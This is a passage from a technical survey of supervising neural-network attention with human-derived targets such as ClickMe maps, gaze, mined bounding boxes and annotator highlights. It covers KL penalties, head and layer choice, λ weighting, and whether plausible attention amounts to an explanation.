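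*Learning What and Where to Attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) reduced the cost by turning annotation into a game called ClickMe. Players painted the parts of a photograph that best showed what the object was, while a neural network tried to recognise it from those parts alone. Players earned more points the faster the network succeeded. The game's 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps for 196,499 images. In 47% of rounds the network did not recognise the object within the seven-second limit, but Linsley and colleagues kept those maps too. Players favoured animals' faces, even on snakes, and the fronts of vehicles.

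They also tested whether the maps marked useful evidence. They flashed partly masked pictures at 120 people, who had to decide quickly whether each showed an animal. Half saw the parts that ClickMe players had painted, and half saw the parts that had attracted people looking at the pictures with no task. Accuracy reached its maximum when 6% of the pixels were visible with the ClickMe maps, but only when the whole picture was visible with the free-viewing maps. Maps made for object recognition are therefore the better target for a network that has to recognise objects.

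### Recorded gaze

Gaze is attractive because a device can record where people look while they do the task. It is also already close to a distribution. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, divided the time each reader spent on each word by that reader's total time, then averaged over readers. They estimate that recording gaze in a laboratory costs at least as much as collecting highlights. Webcams are much cheaper but less accurate. In a calibration test of how well the software located people's gaze, average accuracy ranged from 31% to 39% across three languages.

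The readers in Brandl and colleagues' data were looking for the answer to a question, so the researchers could check how well gaze identified the words of the answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, gaze scored between 0.59 and 0.73 on average. The signal is weak partly because the English texts averaged 97 tokens and the answers fewer than three, so readers spent much of their time on words they had to read before ruling them out. Longer reading times also went with wrong answers, which suggests that gaze partly measures difficulty.

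Gaze on images also differs when people make mistakes. *AiR* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tracked people's eyes while they answered questions about pictures. It compared gaze for correct and incorrect answers on the 934 questions that received both. When a question required relating one object to another, the score for attention on the necessary regions was 3.58 for correct answers and 2.38 for incorrect ones. A target that averages over everyone therefore includes the gaze of people who were looking in the wrong place.

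To supervise a transformer with gaze data, developers have to map the data onto the image patches the model uses. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) converts a pixel-level heatmap into a distribution over patches, and *GazeAct* (2026) uses a similar target for robots that handle objects. The robots need no gaze data after training. *Gaze-Regularized VLMs for Ego-Centric Behavior Understanding* (2026) starts from a binary heatmap, which can record whether a person looked at a place but not for how long.

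### Boxes drawn for other purposes

Large image datasets already contain boxes around objects, and reusing these boxes is much cheaper than collecting new maps. *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning* (2016) reused them to train networks that write captions. Where a dataset links a caption word to a region, the method shrinks the region to the size of the attention grid and rescales it to sum to one. Where the dataset gives only each object's class, the method uses the classes as weaker supervision. Words such as "a" and "is" have no region, so the penalty doesn't apply to them.

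Some networks attend to a list of candidate boxes instead of a grid. For these, Chen, Jiang and colleagues took the regions needed to answer each question from existing annotations, measured how much each candidate box overlapped with them, and divided each overlap by the total. If the question is whether there is a red bottle on the table and the answer is no, there is no region to mark, as with harmless posts. For such questions, they used the 20 kinds of object that most often appear with the missing one, which is a reasonable guess at where a person would check.

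### Mining targets from Visual Genome

Zhang and colleagues derived their attention targets for visual question answering from Visual Genome, a dataset of about 108,000 photographs with questions and answers. Each photograph also has, on average, short descriptions of 50 regions and the names of 30 objects, with a bounding box for each region and object.

They linked questions to boxes by matching words, using only nouns and verbs. Two words match if they are identical, share a dictionary form, belong to the same group of synonyms in the lexical database WordNet, or appear as aliases in Visual Genome. The rule then selects two kinds of target:

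- **Region:** the description that shares the most words with the question and answer, provided it shares at least two.
- **Objects:** every box whose name matches a noun in the question or answer. If the rule has found a region, the box must lie inside it.

The rule matched the question "What are the people doing?" and its answer, "talking", to a description of men talking. "Men" reduces to "man", which has "people" as an alias, and "talking" matches directly. For counting questions, Zhang and colleagues used the region to find the objects and then dropped it, because a person has to count the objects. Another filter removed duplicate boxes for the same object.

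About 700,000 of 1 million questions received at least one valid label. The labels cost almost nothing, but they depend on shared vocabulary, so they miss relevant regions described in different words. Each box also includes any background inside it.

The network divides each picture into a 14 × 14 grid and produces two attention maps, so Zhang and colleagues trained one on the objects and the other on the region. Each cell's ground-truth value is the number of selected boxes that cover it, divided by the sum of these counts over all cells. If two boxes cover ten cells each and overlap in two, the shared cells get 0.10 each and the other 16 get 0.05 each.

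The loss adds a KL term to the cross-entropy (CE) of the answer:

loss = CE + α(t) · KL(target ‖ attention)

α(t) = 0.5 (1 + cos(πt / t_max))

Here α is the penalty weight λ, and t is the training step. The weight falls from 1 at the start of training to 0.85 a quarter of the way through, 0.5 at the midpoint, 0.15 at three quarters and zero at the end. It is always zero for questions without labels.

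Zhang and colleagues gradually reduce the penalty's weight during training because the labels are partly subjective. They argue that the labels should guide the network's attention early on, and that the network should then learn its attention without that constraint. In one picture they show, the trained attention seems to them more accurate than the human map in VQA-HAT.

Researchers added the penalty to three existing systems and compared the attention with two sets of human maps, VQA-HAT and VQA-X. For VQA-X, people outlined the objects that justified the answer, so its maps are more tightly localised than those in VQA-HAT.

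| System | Rank correlation, VQA-HAT | Rank correlation, VQA-X | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCB | 0.276 | 0.261 | 62.27 |
| MCB, decaying penalty | 0.517 | 0.375 | 62.24 |
| MCB, penalty weight fixed at 1 | 0.580 | 0.396 | 60.51 |
| MFB | 0.276 | 0.299 | 65.22 |
| MFB, decaying penalty | 0.416 | 0.335 | 65.36 |
| MFH | 0.354 | 0.350 | 66.17 |
| MFH, decaying penalty | 0.483 | 0.376 | 66.31 |

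People agree with each other at 0.623 on VQA-HAT, so for MCB the decaying penalty closed about 70% of the gap to human agreement and the fixed penalty closed almost 90%. The fixed penalty lowered accuracy by nearly two points. Zhang and colleagues observed that the attention loss dominated the last steps of training, which made the answers worse. The decaying penalty has vanished by the end of training, but most of the agreement remains, so the task loss evidently did little to undo it.

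The gains on VQA-HAT are less impressive next to the central blob, which scores 0.458, higher than the supervised MFB and not far below the supervised MFH. Objects that people ask about tend to be near the middle of a picture, so the mined boxes probably are too, and part of the improvement may be a learned preference for the centre. Unlike Das and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with the centre-biased maps removed.

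The study also measured only accuracy and agreement with people, not faithfulness. For MCB, attention moved much closer to the human maps while accuracy stayed within 0.03 points. The results don't show whether the network answered equally well from different evidence or relied on the same evidence as before.

### Training a network to predict human maps

Qiao, Dong and Xu (2017), in *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering*, argued against using object outlines as targets because some questions, such as "Is it a sunny day?", can't be answered by looking at a single object. They preferred human attention maps, but VQA-HAT covers only about a tenth of the questions in its parent dataset. They therefore trained a network on VQA-HAT to predict where a person would look, and used its predictions as targets for every question in the larger VQA v2.0.

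The predicted maps had a rank correlation of 0.668 with human maps, higher than the 0.623 between different people's maps. This can happen because individual maps are noisy, and a network trained on thousands of them learns what they have in common. If every map were a shared pattern plus independent noise, a perfect prediction of the pattern would correlate with individual maps at about √0.623, or 0.79.

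The network's design may also have helped it learn the centre bias. It produces three rough attention maps, then merges them using a small recurrent network and a final layer. The final layer has an adjustable constant for each of the 196 cells, so it can store the average human map regardless of the image. When Qiao and colleagues averaged the rough maps instead, the correlation was only 0.411.

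Using these predictions as targets raised accuracy from 61.55% to 61.66% for a system with one attention map and from 61.84% to 61.99% for a system with two. Qiao and colleagues conclude that human-like attention improves performance, but gains this small could easily be due to chance. Their penalty was squared error instead of KL, and they applied it to a separate merged map. It affected the weights that combine the image features only indirectly, so the merged map could become human-like while those weights did not. The paper includes examples of the supervised attention but reports no correlation for it.

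Chen, Jiang and colleagues later tested both approaches on GQA, another dataset of questions about images. Accuracy was 51.31% without attention supervision, 49.96% with Qiao and colleagues' predicted human maps and 52.96% with Zhang and colleagues' mined boxes. However, they were promoting their own method, which borrowed the cosine decay and scored 53.46%.

### When annotators disagree

Using any of the targets so far means assuming that there is a right place to attend. Annotators often disagree about where it is, partly because some mark more than others. The film review annotators highlighted between 5.0 and 11.4 phrases per review on average. The most thorough annotator's highlights overlapped with 80% of the phrases marked by the least thorough, whose highlights overlapped with only 40% of the phrases marked by the most thorough. Instructions also affect how much annotators mark. Herrewijnen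 and colleagues point out that some studies ask for all the relevant words and most ask for just enough to support the label, so highlights from different datasets are not directly comparable.

Annotators also disagree about the evidence itself. In film reviews, some of the phrases that one annotator gave as reasons for a positive label overlapped with another's reasons for a negative one. In hate speech datasets, agreement on what to highlight is 0.49 for HateXplain and 0.62 for the Portuguese HateBRXplain, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

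Developers have to combine conflicting highlights into one target. Muscato and colleagues reproduce a HateXplain post in which three annotators together marked nine different words. The table shows the target value each word would get under four rules for combining the highlights.

| Words | Marked by | Union | Majority vote | Intersection | Soft average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "immigration", "islamic", "progressives", "globalists" | 3 of 3 | 0.111 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.158 |
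| "illegal", "liberal" | 2 of 3 | 0.111 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.105 |
| "culture", "refugees", "idiot" | 1 of 3 | 0.111 | 0 | 0 | 0.053 |

The union gives one annotator's stray highlight the same weight as a unanimous one. The intersection keeps only the words that every annotator highlighted, and with many annotators there may be none. Majority vote is the common compromise, but it discards "idiot", which only one annotator highlighted. That annotator had labelled the post offensive, while the other two had labelled it hate speech, so combining their highlights mixes reasons for different answers.

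The soft average in the table divides each word's count by the total of 19 highlights, which gives the annotator who marked eight words more influence than the one who marked five. Converting each annotator's highlights to a distribution before averaging weights them equally. Penalising the network with forward KL separately for each annotator has the same effect as penalising it once, with the same total weight, for diverging from this average, because the gradient of forward KL is attention minus target.

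Mathew and colleagues use a different soft target. They average the annotators' zeros and ones for each word and apply a softmax, with a temperature tuned on held-out data. The temperature controls how much of the annotators' disagreement remains in the target. In a 23-word post where every annotator marked the same five words, those words together get only 43% of the target at a temperature of 1, but 98% at 0.2. At 0.2, however, a word marked by two of three annotators gets only 19% of the weight of a unanimous word, although its average is two thirds as high, so the target can end up close to the intersection, which includes only the words every annotator marked.

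It is hard to say which rule works best. Muscato and colleagues compared majority vote with the union in the same system. On HateXplain, comprehensiveness was similar, at 0.417 for majority vote and 0.428 for the union. On HateBRXplain, majority vote did far better, at 0.454 against 0.259. That dataset has only two annotators per comment, so majority vote presumably kept only the words both marked, and the result favours doing so. These figures again come from single runs.

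Averaging annotations loses information that no rule can recover. If half the annotators think one phrase decides the label and half choose another, the soft average is the same as if they all thought the two phrases mattered equally. A network that matches this average perfectly has attention that none of the annotators would have chosen.

Disagreement between annotators matters more when it follows social groups. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, collected rationales from six demographic groups, balanced by age and ethnicity, and found that the groups disagreed systematically. The explanations of 16 transformer models agreed best with the rationales of annotators who were older, white or both. Herrewijnen and colleagues take this as a sign that there may be no uniform "human" reasoning to compare a model with.

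If they are right, anyone reporting a plausibility score has to specify whose judgement it measures, and agreement between annotators is the natural benchmark for the score. Readers of an explanation can also disagree about its quality. When Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate how sensible a model's highlights were on a scale of 1 to 5, the ratings for one post ranged from 1 to 4.

A single annotator's map isn't the only correct one. Das and colleagues note that any region containing the necessary evidence is also sufficient, and that people could often still answer after someone blacked out random pixels, so the smallest necessary region is not well defined. A network that attends elsewhere may be using equally good evidence, but a divergence penalty towards one map penalizes the difference anyway.

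## Choosing the weight, the layers and the heads

The target is a single distribution, but a transformer has many sets of attention weights that could match it. *Look at Where You Think* (Wang, Wu and Wang, 2026) counts 128 heads that attend directly to the image in Qwen3.5-4B, a small vision-language model. Each head produces new weights for every token the model writes. Developers have to decide which of these weights to supervise, whether to average them first, and how large to make the penalty weight λ. These decisions affect accuracy and determine what a close match between attention and target means.

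### A KL loss for vision-language models

*Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2025) tested several of these choices in one system. A vision-language model turns an image into a sequence of vectors, roughly one per patch, and processes them together with the words of the question. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki observed that the patches most relevant to a question often get little attention when the model answers. They attribute this to ordinary training, which rewards the right next word and gives only a weak signal about which patches to attend to. They therefore added a KL term and fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with it.

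Several of their tasks use drawings made by a program, so the targets come from the geometry of the drawing. For counting how often a red line crosses a blue one, the target is the patches that contain the crossings. For deciding whether a line connects two labelled boxes, the target is the patches along the line. For photographs, they reused existing annotations. If a person had marked the centre of an object, they took the patch at that point. For bounding boxes, they took the patches along the box's longer centre line, which keeps the target away from the background near the edges of the box. They then blurred the marked patches slightly and rescaled the result to sum to one.

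The penalty applies to the last token of the answer. For each head, they take the weights this token places on the image patches, ignore its weights on text, and rescale the rest to sum to one. This gives qₕⱼ, the weight of head h on patch j. They average over the H heads of a layer to get Q, compute the forward KL from the target P, and average over the L layers:

Qⱼ = (1/H) Σₕ qₕⱼ

loss = next-token loss + λ × (1/L) Σₗ KL(P ‖ Qₗ)

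The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in per cent, with λ at 1.

| Task | Base model | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting line crossings | 47.62 | 62.64 | 70.23 |
| Tracing lines between boxes | 49.62 | 53.82 | 62.21 |
| Locating a red cell in a grid | 6.12 | 28.57 | 44.90 |
| Pointing to objects in photographs | 16.79 | 26.28 | 35.77 |
| Finding a described object (RefCOCO, validation set) | 90.05 | 90.65 | 91.45 |

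The crossings test has only about 240 images, so the penalty's gain there is roughly 18 images. That is thin evidence on its own, but the penalty improved both models on each of the first four tasks. It also helped Qwen point to objects in photographs, a task it had not trained on. After training on the grid, Qwen's accuracy on that task was 21.98% with the penalty and 16.05% without it, which was slightly worse than the base model. On RefCOCO, an established benchmark where the base model was already good, the penalty added only 0.6 to 0.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

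### What the rescaled average leaves free

Rescaling each head's weights over the image removes the text from the penalty, because the rescaled weights are a softmax over the image patches' scores alone. Shifting every patch's score by the same amount changes the head's total attention to the image but not q, so the penalty has no gradient in that direction.

In the base models, the last answer token gives the image about 2.33% of its attention in Qwen and 10.93% in LLaVA, averaged across layers. If fine-tuning left Qwen's share unchanged and the attention map matched the target perfectly, the target patches would still receive at most 2.33% of the attention, and the rest would go to text and special tokens. The penalty would stay the same even if the image's share halved. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki report the share only for the base models.

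Other developers leave the total free on purpose. *Attend to Evidence* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the Hu of the sign-language study) rescales attention over the image to control where attention falls within the image, rather than how it is divided between image and text. *FOCUS* (2026) uses a loss that compares attention on relevant tokens with attention on the rest, which also leaves the absolute amounts free. Some evidence suggests that the total matters little for accuracy. Wang and colleagues raised the image scores in four important heads to stop the image's share from shrinking as the model's written reasoning grew, and accuracy went from 74.1% to 74.2%.

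The total attention on the image matters more when the map is used as an explanation. A rescaled map looks the same whether it shows 2% of the attention or 90%. Rescaling each head before averaging can also distort the map. Suppose one head puts 40% of its attention on the image, all on background, and another puts 0.4% on the image, all on the target. The averaged map has half its weight on the target, although the target gets only 1% of the two heads' combined attention to the image. Anyone who publishes such a map should report the totals next to it.

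When the penalty is applied to the average over heads, the average can match the target even if no single head does. Suppose the target is split evenly between two patches. One head has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on them, and the other has 0.1 and 0.9. Their average matches the target exactly, so the penalty is zero, but each head on its own has a KL of 0.51. If the target is zero outside the marked patches, a perfect average keeps every head inside them. In practice the match is imperfect, so heads can put some weight outside, and they can put more there if the target is blurred.

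The gradient makes this kind of division of labour likely. With rⱼ = Pⱼ / Qⱼ, the gradient on one head's score is

∂KL(P ‖ Q) / ∂eₕⱼ = (1/H) qₕⱼ (Σᵢ rᵢqₕᵢ − rⱼ)

With a single head, this reduces to attention minus target, as before. With several heads, the head's own weight remains as a factor, so a head that puts little weight on a patch gets little correction there as long as other heads attend to that patch. Suppose the target is entirely on one patch, and one head gives that patch 0.90 of its weight while another gives it 0.01. The table compares averaging the heads before computing the KL with computing a KL for each head and averaging the results.

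| Gradient on the target patch | Head with weight 0.90 | Head with weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the heads, then one KL | −0.099 | −0.011 |
| One KL per head, then average | −0.050 | −0.495 |

Averaging attention across heads before computing the divergence mostly strengthens the head that already attends to the target. It also removes much of forward KL's usual advantage, which is that it corrects positions with almost no attention.

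Even without supervision, a few heads can account for most of the pattern in an attention map averaged over all heads. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) shows maps from a model that has to find a described object. The average over all heads concentrates on the object, and so does the average over only 20 heads. The concentration largely disappears when those 20 are left out of the average.

### Which heads

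In *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models* (2019), Garg and colleagues trained one attention head to match word alignments. They chose the penultimate layer because its attention already tended to resemble word alignments, and picked one of its heads arbitrarily. They left the other heads unsupervised so that the model could either use the supervised head or depend more on the rest. This design is reasonable for translation but poor for anyone who wants to read the supervised head as an explanation, because the model can satisfy the penalty with that head and translate with the others.

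Stacey, Belinkov and Rei selected heads by experiment in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*. They supervised each of the 12 heads in BERT's final layer to see which benefited most, then compared supervising the top one, three, six, nine and twelve. Supervising three worked best, raising test accuracy from 89.77% to 90.17%. An earlier method that they adapted, which applies KL to the average of all the heads, reached 89.99%, though it also uses a different loss. They suggest that heads have different roles, so pushing all of them in the same direction can do harm. Supervising the final layer also affected other layers. In the layer just below, the share of attention on the first of the two sentences rose from 31.1% to 54.8%.

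These heads benefited from supervision, but that doesn't show how much the answer depends on them. Wang and colleagues tested this by switching heads off. They ranked the 128 heads by how much more attention each gave to the relevant part of an image than to other areas of the same size, on 96 questions, regardless of whether the model answered correctly. Switching off the top four lowered accuracy to 60.3%, compared with 73.5% when they switched off four random heads in the same layers. They also supervised the top ten heads and then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. The resulting model was 1.8 points more accurate than one trained the same way without the attention loss (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.9).

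I think this is the best way to choose heads if the attention is meant to explain anything, because it starts from heads that matter. But the test is run on the model before supervision, so a developer would have to repeat it afterwards.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki got a different result when they restricted the penalty to a few heads. The table gives accuracy on line crossings.

| Weights under the penalty | Accuracy (%) |
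|---|---|
| None | 62.64 |
| All layers, heads averaged within each | 70.23 |
| All layers, each head separately | 67.26 |
| Five selected heads | 64.84 |
| Top four layers | 68.73 |
| Middle layers (13 to 16) | 63.00 |
| Last layer only | 65.43 |

They selected the five heads by how much attention each gave to the image and to the target patches, but did not check whether the answers depended on those heads. This may be why the selection worked so much worse than in the other two studies, though the models and tasks also differ.

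Developers also have to choose the token whose attention they supervise. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki use the last answer token because it can draw on everything before it. This can be the wrong choice in a model that writes out its reasoning. When Wang and colleagues compared the relevant object with an equally large piece of background, their selected heads gave the object about 75% of the attention at tokens that stated a visual fact, but only 50%, or no preference, at the final answer. They therefore supervised the tokens that state facts. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) instead adds a special token before the reasoning and trains its attention in a chosen set of heads. A good map for that token shows where it attends, but not whether the later reasoning uses the information it gathered.

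### Which layers

No layer is best in every system, so a choice that works in one may not carry over to another. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki got their best results by applying the penalty to all layers, and applying it only to the middle layers was barely better than no penalty. In the sign-language model of Hu and colleagues, two middle layers, 13 and 16, gave the largest gain, while shallow and final layers gave less or none. *Perception or Reasoning?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that supervising only the last layer worked best. Supervising the top four or eight layers did worse, and supervising the top 16 or all of them did much worse. That study trained with reinforcement learning and took the target from the attention behind the model's own best answer, so its finding doesn't contradict the result on line crossings.

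Some developers choose layers by reasoning or correlation rather than by testing them. *Attend to Evidence* supervises a layer two-thirds of the way up, where earlier work suggested that the model has refined the visual information but is not yet mainly choosing words. The sign-language researchers chose layers 17 and 19 for their second penalty, on video frames, because translations scored higher when attention there was more concentrated on a few frames. The correlation was about 0.32, so concentration accounted for about a tenth of the variation in scores, and there is no evidence that it caused the better translations.

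The choice of layers can also change how strongly each one is penalized. If λ stays at 1, each layer gets 1/28 of the penalty when the loss is averaged over 28 layers, but the last layer gets all of it when it is the only one supervised. The last layer's 65.43% in the table might therefore partly reflect a penalty that was too strong for a single layer. A fair comparison would require tuning λ separately for each choice of layers.

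### Why λ doesn't transfer between papers

The value of λ has no meaning apart from the two losses it balances. The table lists settings from five systems.

| System | Penalty | Loss it is added to | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esmaeilkhani and Latecki | Forward KL, averaged over all layers | Next-token loss, averaged over tokens | 1.0 |
| Hu and colleagues, sign language | Reverse KL, averaged over frames and two layers | Next-token loss, summed over tokens | 0.15 |
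| Stacey and colleagues, BERT | Squared error, averaged over three heads | Classification loss | 1.0 |
| Hu and colleagues, *Attend to Evidence* | Reverse KL on one layer | Reinforcement-learning loss | 0.001 |
| Yang and colleagues | Jensen-Shannon divergence on the last layer | Reinforcement-learning loss | 1.0 |

A weight of 1.0 is far weaker for squared error than for forward KL. In the earlier example of 500 tokens with one marked, forward KL gave the marked token's score a gradient about 250 times as large as squared error did. Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL, never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), whereas KL has no upper limit.

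Whether the loss terms are summed or averaged matters just as much. The sign-language paper writes the next-token loss as a sum. For a translation of 20 tokens, a λ of 0.15 with that sum has the same effect as a λ of 0.0075 with an average. Similarly, a λ of 1 on a penalty averaged over 28 layers equals a λ of 0.036 on the sum over layers. To reproduce a paper's setting, readers need to know what it sums and what it averages as well as its λ.

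A more portable measure is the size of the gradient that each loss produces. Wang and colleagues found that the raw gradients of their two losses differed by orders of magnitude, so in the fine-tuning stage they reset the weight at every update:

weight = 0.1 × f × (size of the task gradient) / (size of the attention gradient)

Here f is the share of examples in the batch that have attention labels. If every example has a label, the attention term's gradient is a tenth the size of the task gradient, whatever units the losses use. A forward KL gradient normally shrinks as attention approaches the target, but this rule has the side effect of scaling it back up, so it stays the same size relative to the task gradient even when the match is nearly perfect.

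A small penalty can still have a large effect because it always pushes attention in the same direction. Wang and colleagues used a fixed weight of 0.01 in the reinforcement-learning stage and measured gradients on eight groups of answers where the attention term was active. The gradient from answer rewards was more than ten times as large as the gradient from the attention term, but it increased the heads' preference for the relevant region in only two groups, while the attention term increased it in all eight. Over 50 steps, this preference rose from 0.76 to 0.86.

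For a single set of weights, it is possible to say roughly what λ controls. Suppose training could move each score freely, and let gⱼ be the gradient of the task loss on score j. With forward KL, training settles where the two gradients cancel:

αⱼ − pⱼ = −gⱼ / λ

If the task loss would still fall with more weight on a word, with a gradient of −0.1, attention settles 0.1 above the target when λ is 1 and 0.01 above it when λ is 10. The gap therefore shows where the weights that suit the task differ from the target. A large λ shrinks the gap without removing this conflict, so very close agreement at a high λ is little evidence of which weights the task needed. This analysis is only approximate for real networks, because their scores share parameters.

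The weight λ is best chosen by searching a wide range of values on examples kept apart from the test set. Researchers in hate speech detection have tried values from 0 to 100. Stacey and colleagues tried 0.2 to 1.8 on validation data and chose 1.0 for BERT but 0.8 for a newer model. Yang and colleagues' results dropped by about two points when they changed λ from 1.0 to either 0.2 or 5.0.

### Changing λ during training, and examples without labels

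λ need not stay constant. Besides the cosine decay that Zhang and colleagues used, there is a faster schedule in Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, which trains language models to attend to words that an assistant model has identified as causes of the answer. Its weight falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, every epoch (one pass through the data), so in the fourth epoch it is 5% of what it was in the first.

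Han and colleagues compared the decay with a constant weight of 1 on four datasets. Average accuracy was 64.03% with the decay and 63.66% without it, but the constant weight did better by more than two points on one dataset. The constant penalty was also more than twice as strong over all of training, so the small difference might come from strength rather than timing. There is better evidence that the penalty can stop early without losing its effect on attention. When Wang and colleagues removed the attention loss for the last 50 steps, the heads' preference for the relevant region stayed at 0.76.

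The simplest way to handle examples without a target is to set their attention penalty to zero and train on the task as usual. The sign-language researchers did this when they added 984 hours of video without hand and face labels to their 80 labelled hours. The penalty raised BLEU-4 from 13.89 to 14.55, a gain of 0.66, about the same as the 0.63 gain when every video had labels. Labelling a small share of the examples can apparently be enough, presumably because the model uses the same parameters for all examples.

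How the penalty is averaged determines how much each labelled example counts. During reinforcement learning, *Attend to Evidence* and Wang and colleagues apply the penalty only to correct answers, because attention may be unreliable when the answer is wrong. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a question and two are correct. *Attend to Evidence* divides the total penalty by the number of correct answers, which gives each a weight of 1/2, while Wang and colleagues divide by the number of all answers, which gives each a weight of 1/8. Dividing by the number of labelled examples gives scarce labels more influence, along with any errors in them.

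### What λ is tuned for

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki chose λ by accuracy on line crossings.

| λ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 62.64 | 67.03 | 68.98 | 69.96 | 70.23 | 68.86 | 67.77 |

Accuracy peaks at λ = 1.0, but the lead over 0.75 amounts to less than one test image, and all the settings from 0.25 to 1.5 lie within about eight images of each other. It is therefore safer to conclude that any moderate λ helped than that 1.0 is best. The best figure in the sweep is also the headline result, so λ seems to have been chosen on the test images, which would make that result slightly optimistic.

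The sweep includes no measure of faithfulness or of agreement with the target. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki nevertheless write that the improved attention "yields better explainability", and they point to the maps, which do look much better. That is evidence of plausibility, as is their finding that patches with a crossing got less attention than the average patch before the penalty and more afterwards.

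One reason for doubt is that the model without the penalty counted correctly for 62.64% of the images, even though its last answer token gave the relevant patches less attention than average. Much of the information probably reached the answer by another route, such as the words of the question, which come after the image and can attend to it. The penalty neither supervises nor blocks that route. To find out whether the trained model still relied on it, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki would have had to redirect the last token's attention and see whether the count changed, but they report no such test.

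## The view that attention matching human evidence is an explanation

Supporters of this view point out that attention weights are part of the computation. In a classifier with one weighted sum, the final layers receive information about the text only through that sum, so the weights help produce the decision. They argue that if training puts the weights on the evidence a person would cite, the network then uses the right evidence, and anyone can check this by looking at the weights, without a separate explanation method.

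Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues make this case in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*. Gradient methods and LIME need extra computation for every text, and developers can't easily constrain them to give explanations that ordinary users would accept. A model already computes attention weights when it makes a prediction, and developers can shape those weights with a penalty. Other researchers had shown that a network can often keep its predictions while its attention map changes a lot. Nguyen and colleagues concede that this makes attention a weak guide to what the model did, but they argue that it also lets developers choose a map that people can understand. But if the network would make the same prediction with a different map, it is hard to see how the chosen map shows why the network made it.

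Another defence is that agreement with people, or plausibility, is the right standard anyway. *Learning to Explain* (2026) calls plausibility the more principled measure for high-stakes uses where people must interpret the output. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026), which trains attention on words that experts linked to moral categories, calls the resulting explanations "inherently interpretable".

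Whether plausibility is enough depends on what the explanation is for. Good highlights help a moderator judge whether a post breaks the rules, regardless of how the classifier reached its answer. But a user who suspects that the classifier flags every post about immigrants needs to know what it based its decision on, and highlights trained to match human judgement can't show that by themselves.

### What human judges preferred

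Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) argued in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* that if explanations are for people, people should judge them. They trained two networks on the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had annotated. Both networks turn each sentence into a vector and represent the review by a weighted sum of these vectors. One learns the weights from the review labels alone. In the other, the weight on a sentence is the estimated probability that an annotator would mark it as a rationale. This second network is supervised without a KL term, and its weights need not sum to one.

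Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw two copies of a review and its classification. Each copy highlighted the three sentences that one of the networks weighted most. The workers chose the copy whose highlights better supported the classification, or called them equal. Strout and colleagues used only the 166 test reviews that both networks classified correctly, excluded workers who failed a check question, and required at least two workers to agree. They also compared the unsupervised network's highlighted sentences with randomly chosen ones.

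| Comparison | First preferred (%) | Second preferred (%) | Equal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised or unsupervised weights | 43.47 | 20.48 | 36.14 |
| Unsupervised weights or random sentences | 57.23 | 15.66 | 27.12 |

Supervised weights did better on about 72 reviews and worse on 34, a difference too large to attribute to chance. For one positive review, the supervised network's top sentence was "the performances are absolutely breathtaking", while the unsupervised network's top sentence described the society in which the story takes place. Supervision also raised accuracy from 88.5% to 90.0%, but this gain is only three reviews out of 200, and each figure comes from the best of several runs.

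The judges rated how well the sentences supported the answer, so their ratings are evidence of plausibility. A separate program with no connection to the classifier might have done just as well by picking out strongly worded opinions. These weights still have a better claim to be explanations than most attention weights, because the network encodes each sentence separately. A sentence's vector therefore contains nothing from the rest of the review, and a sentence with zero weight contributes nothing to the answer. But there is no test of how much the answer depended on the top three sentences, which matters because the average review has 32.

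Strout and colleagues also looked at reviews that both networks got wrong. The supervised network tended to highlight sentences that supported its wrong answer, while the unsupervised network highlighted more that supported the correct one. The supervised highlights therefore fit the decision better, but the unsupervised ones would have given a reader more reason to doubt it. This is weak evidence, because the accuracy figures imply that there were only about nine such reviews.

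### Plausibility falls as networks get deeper

Nguyen and colleagues studied recurrent networks that mix information between words before attention combines them. They compared three penalties on e-SNLI, HateXplain and a set of restaurant reviews, measuring agreement with human highlights by AUPRC:

- **An entropy penalty** pushes attention onto fewer words and needs no annotations.
- **A KL penalty** pulls attention towards a rule-based map of nouns, verbs and adjectives. These make up 73% of the highlighted words in e-SNLI and over half in the other two datasets.
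- **A highlight penalty** compares each word's sigmoid score with the human annotations.

The highlight penalty increased agreement on all three datasets. It didn't reduce accuracy on hate speech or restaurant reviews, but it did on e-SNLI. Nguyen and colleagues attribute that drop to the annotation instructions, because annotators often left out words that the two sentences shared. A network that has to compare the sentences probably needs those words, though they may be poor highlights for a reader.

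With the sigmoid, the network learns which words to attend to more than how much weight each should get. If two highlighted words have scores of 3 and 5, the sigmoid maps them to 0.95 and 0.99, so the penalty is small for both. But in the weighted sum, softmax gives the second word 7.4 times the weight of the first.

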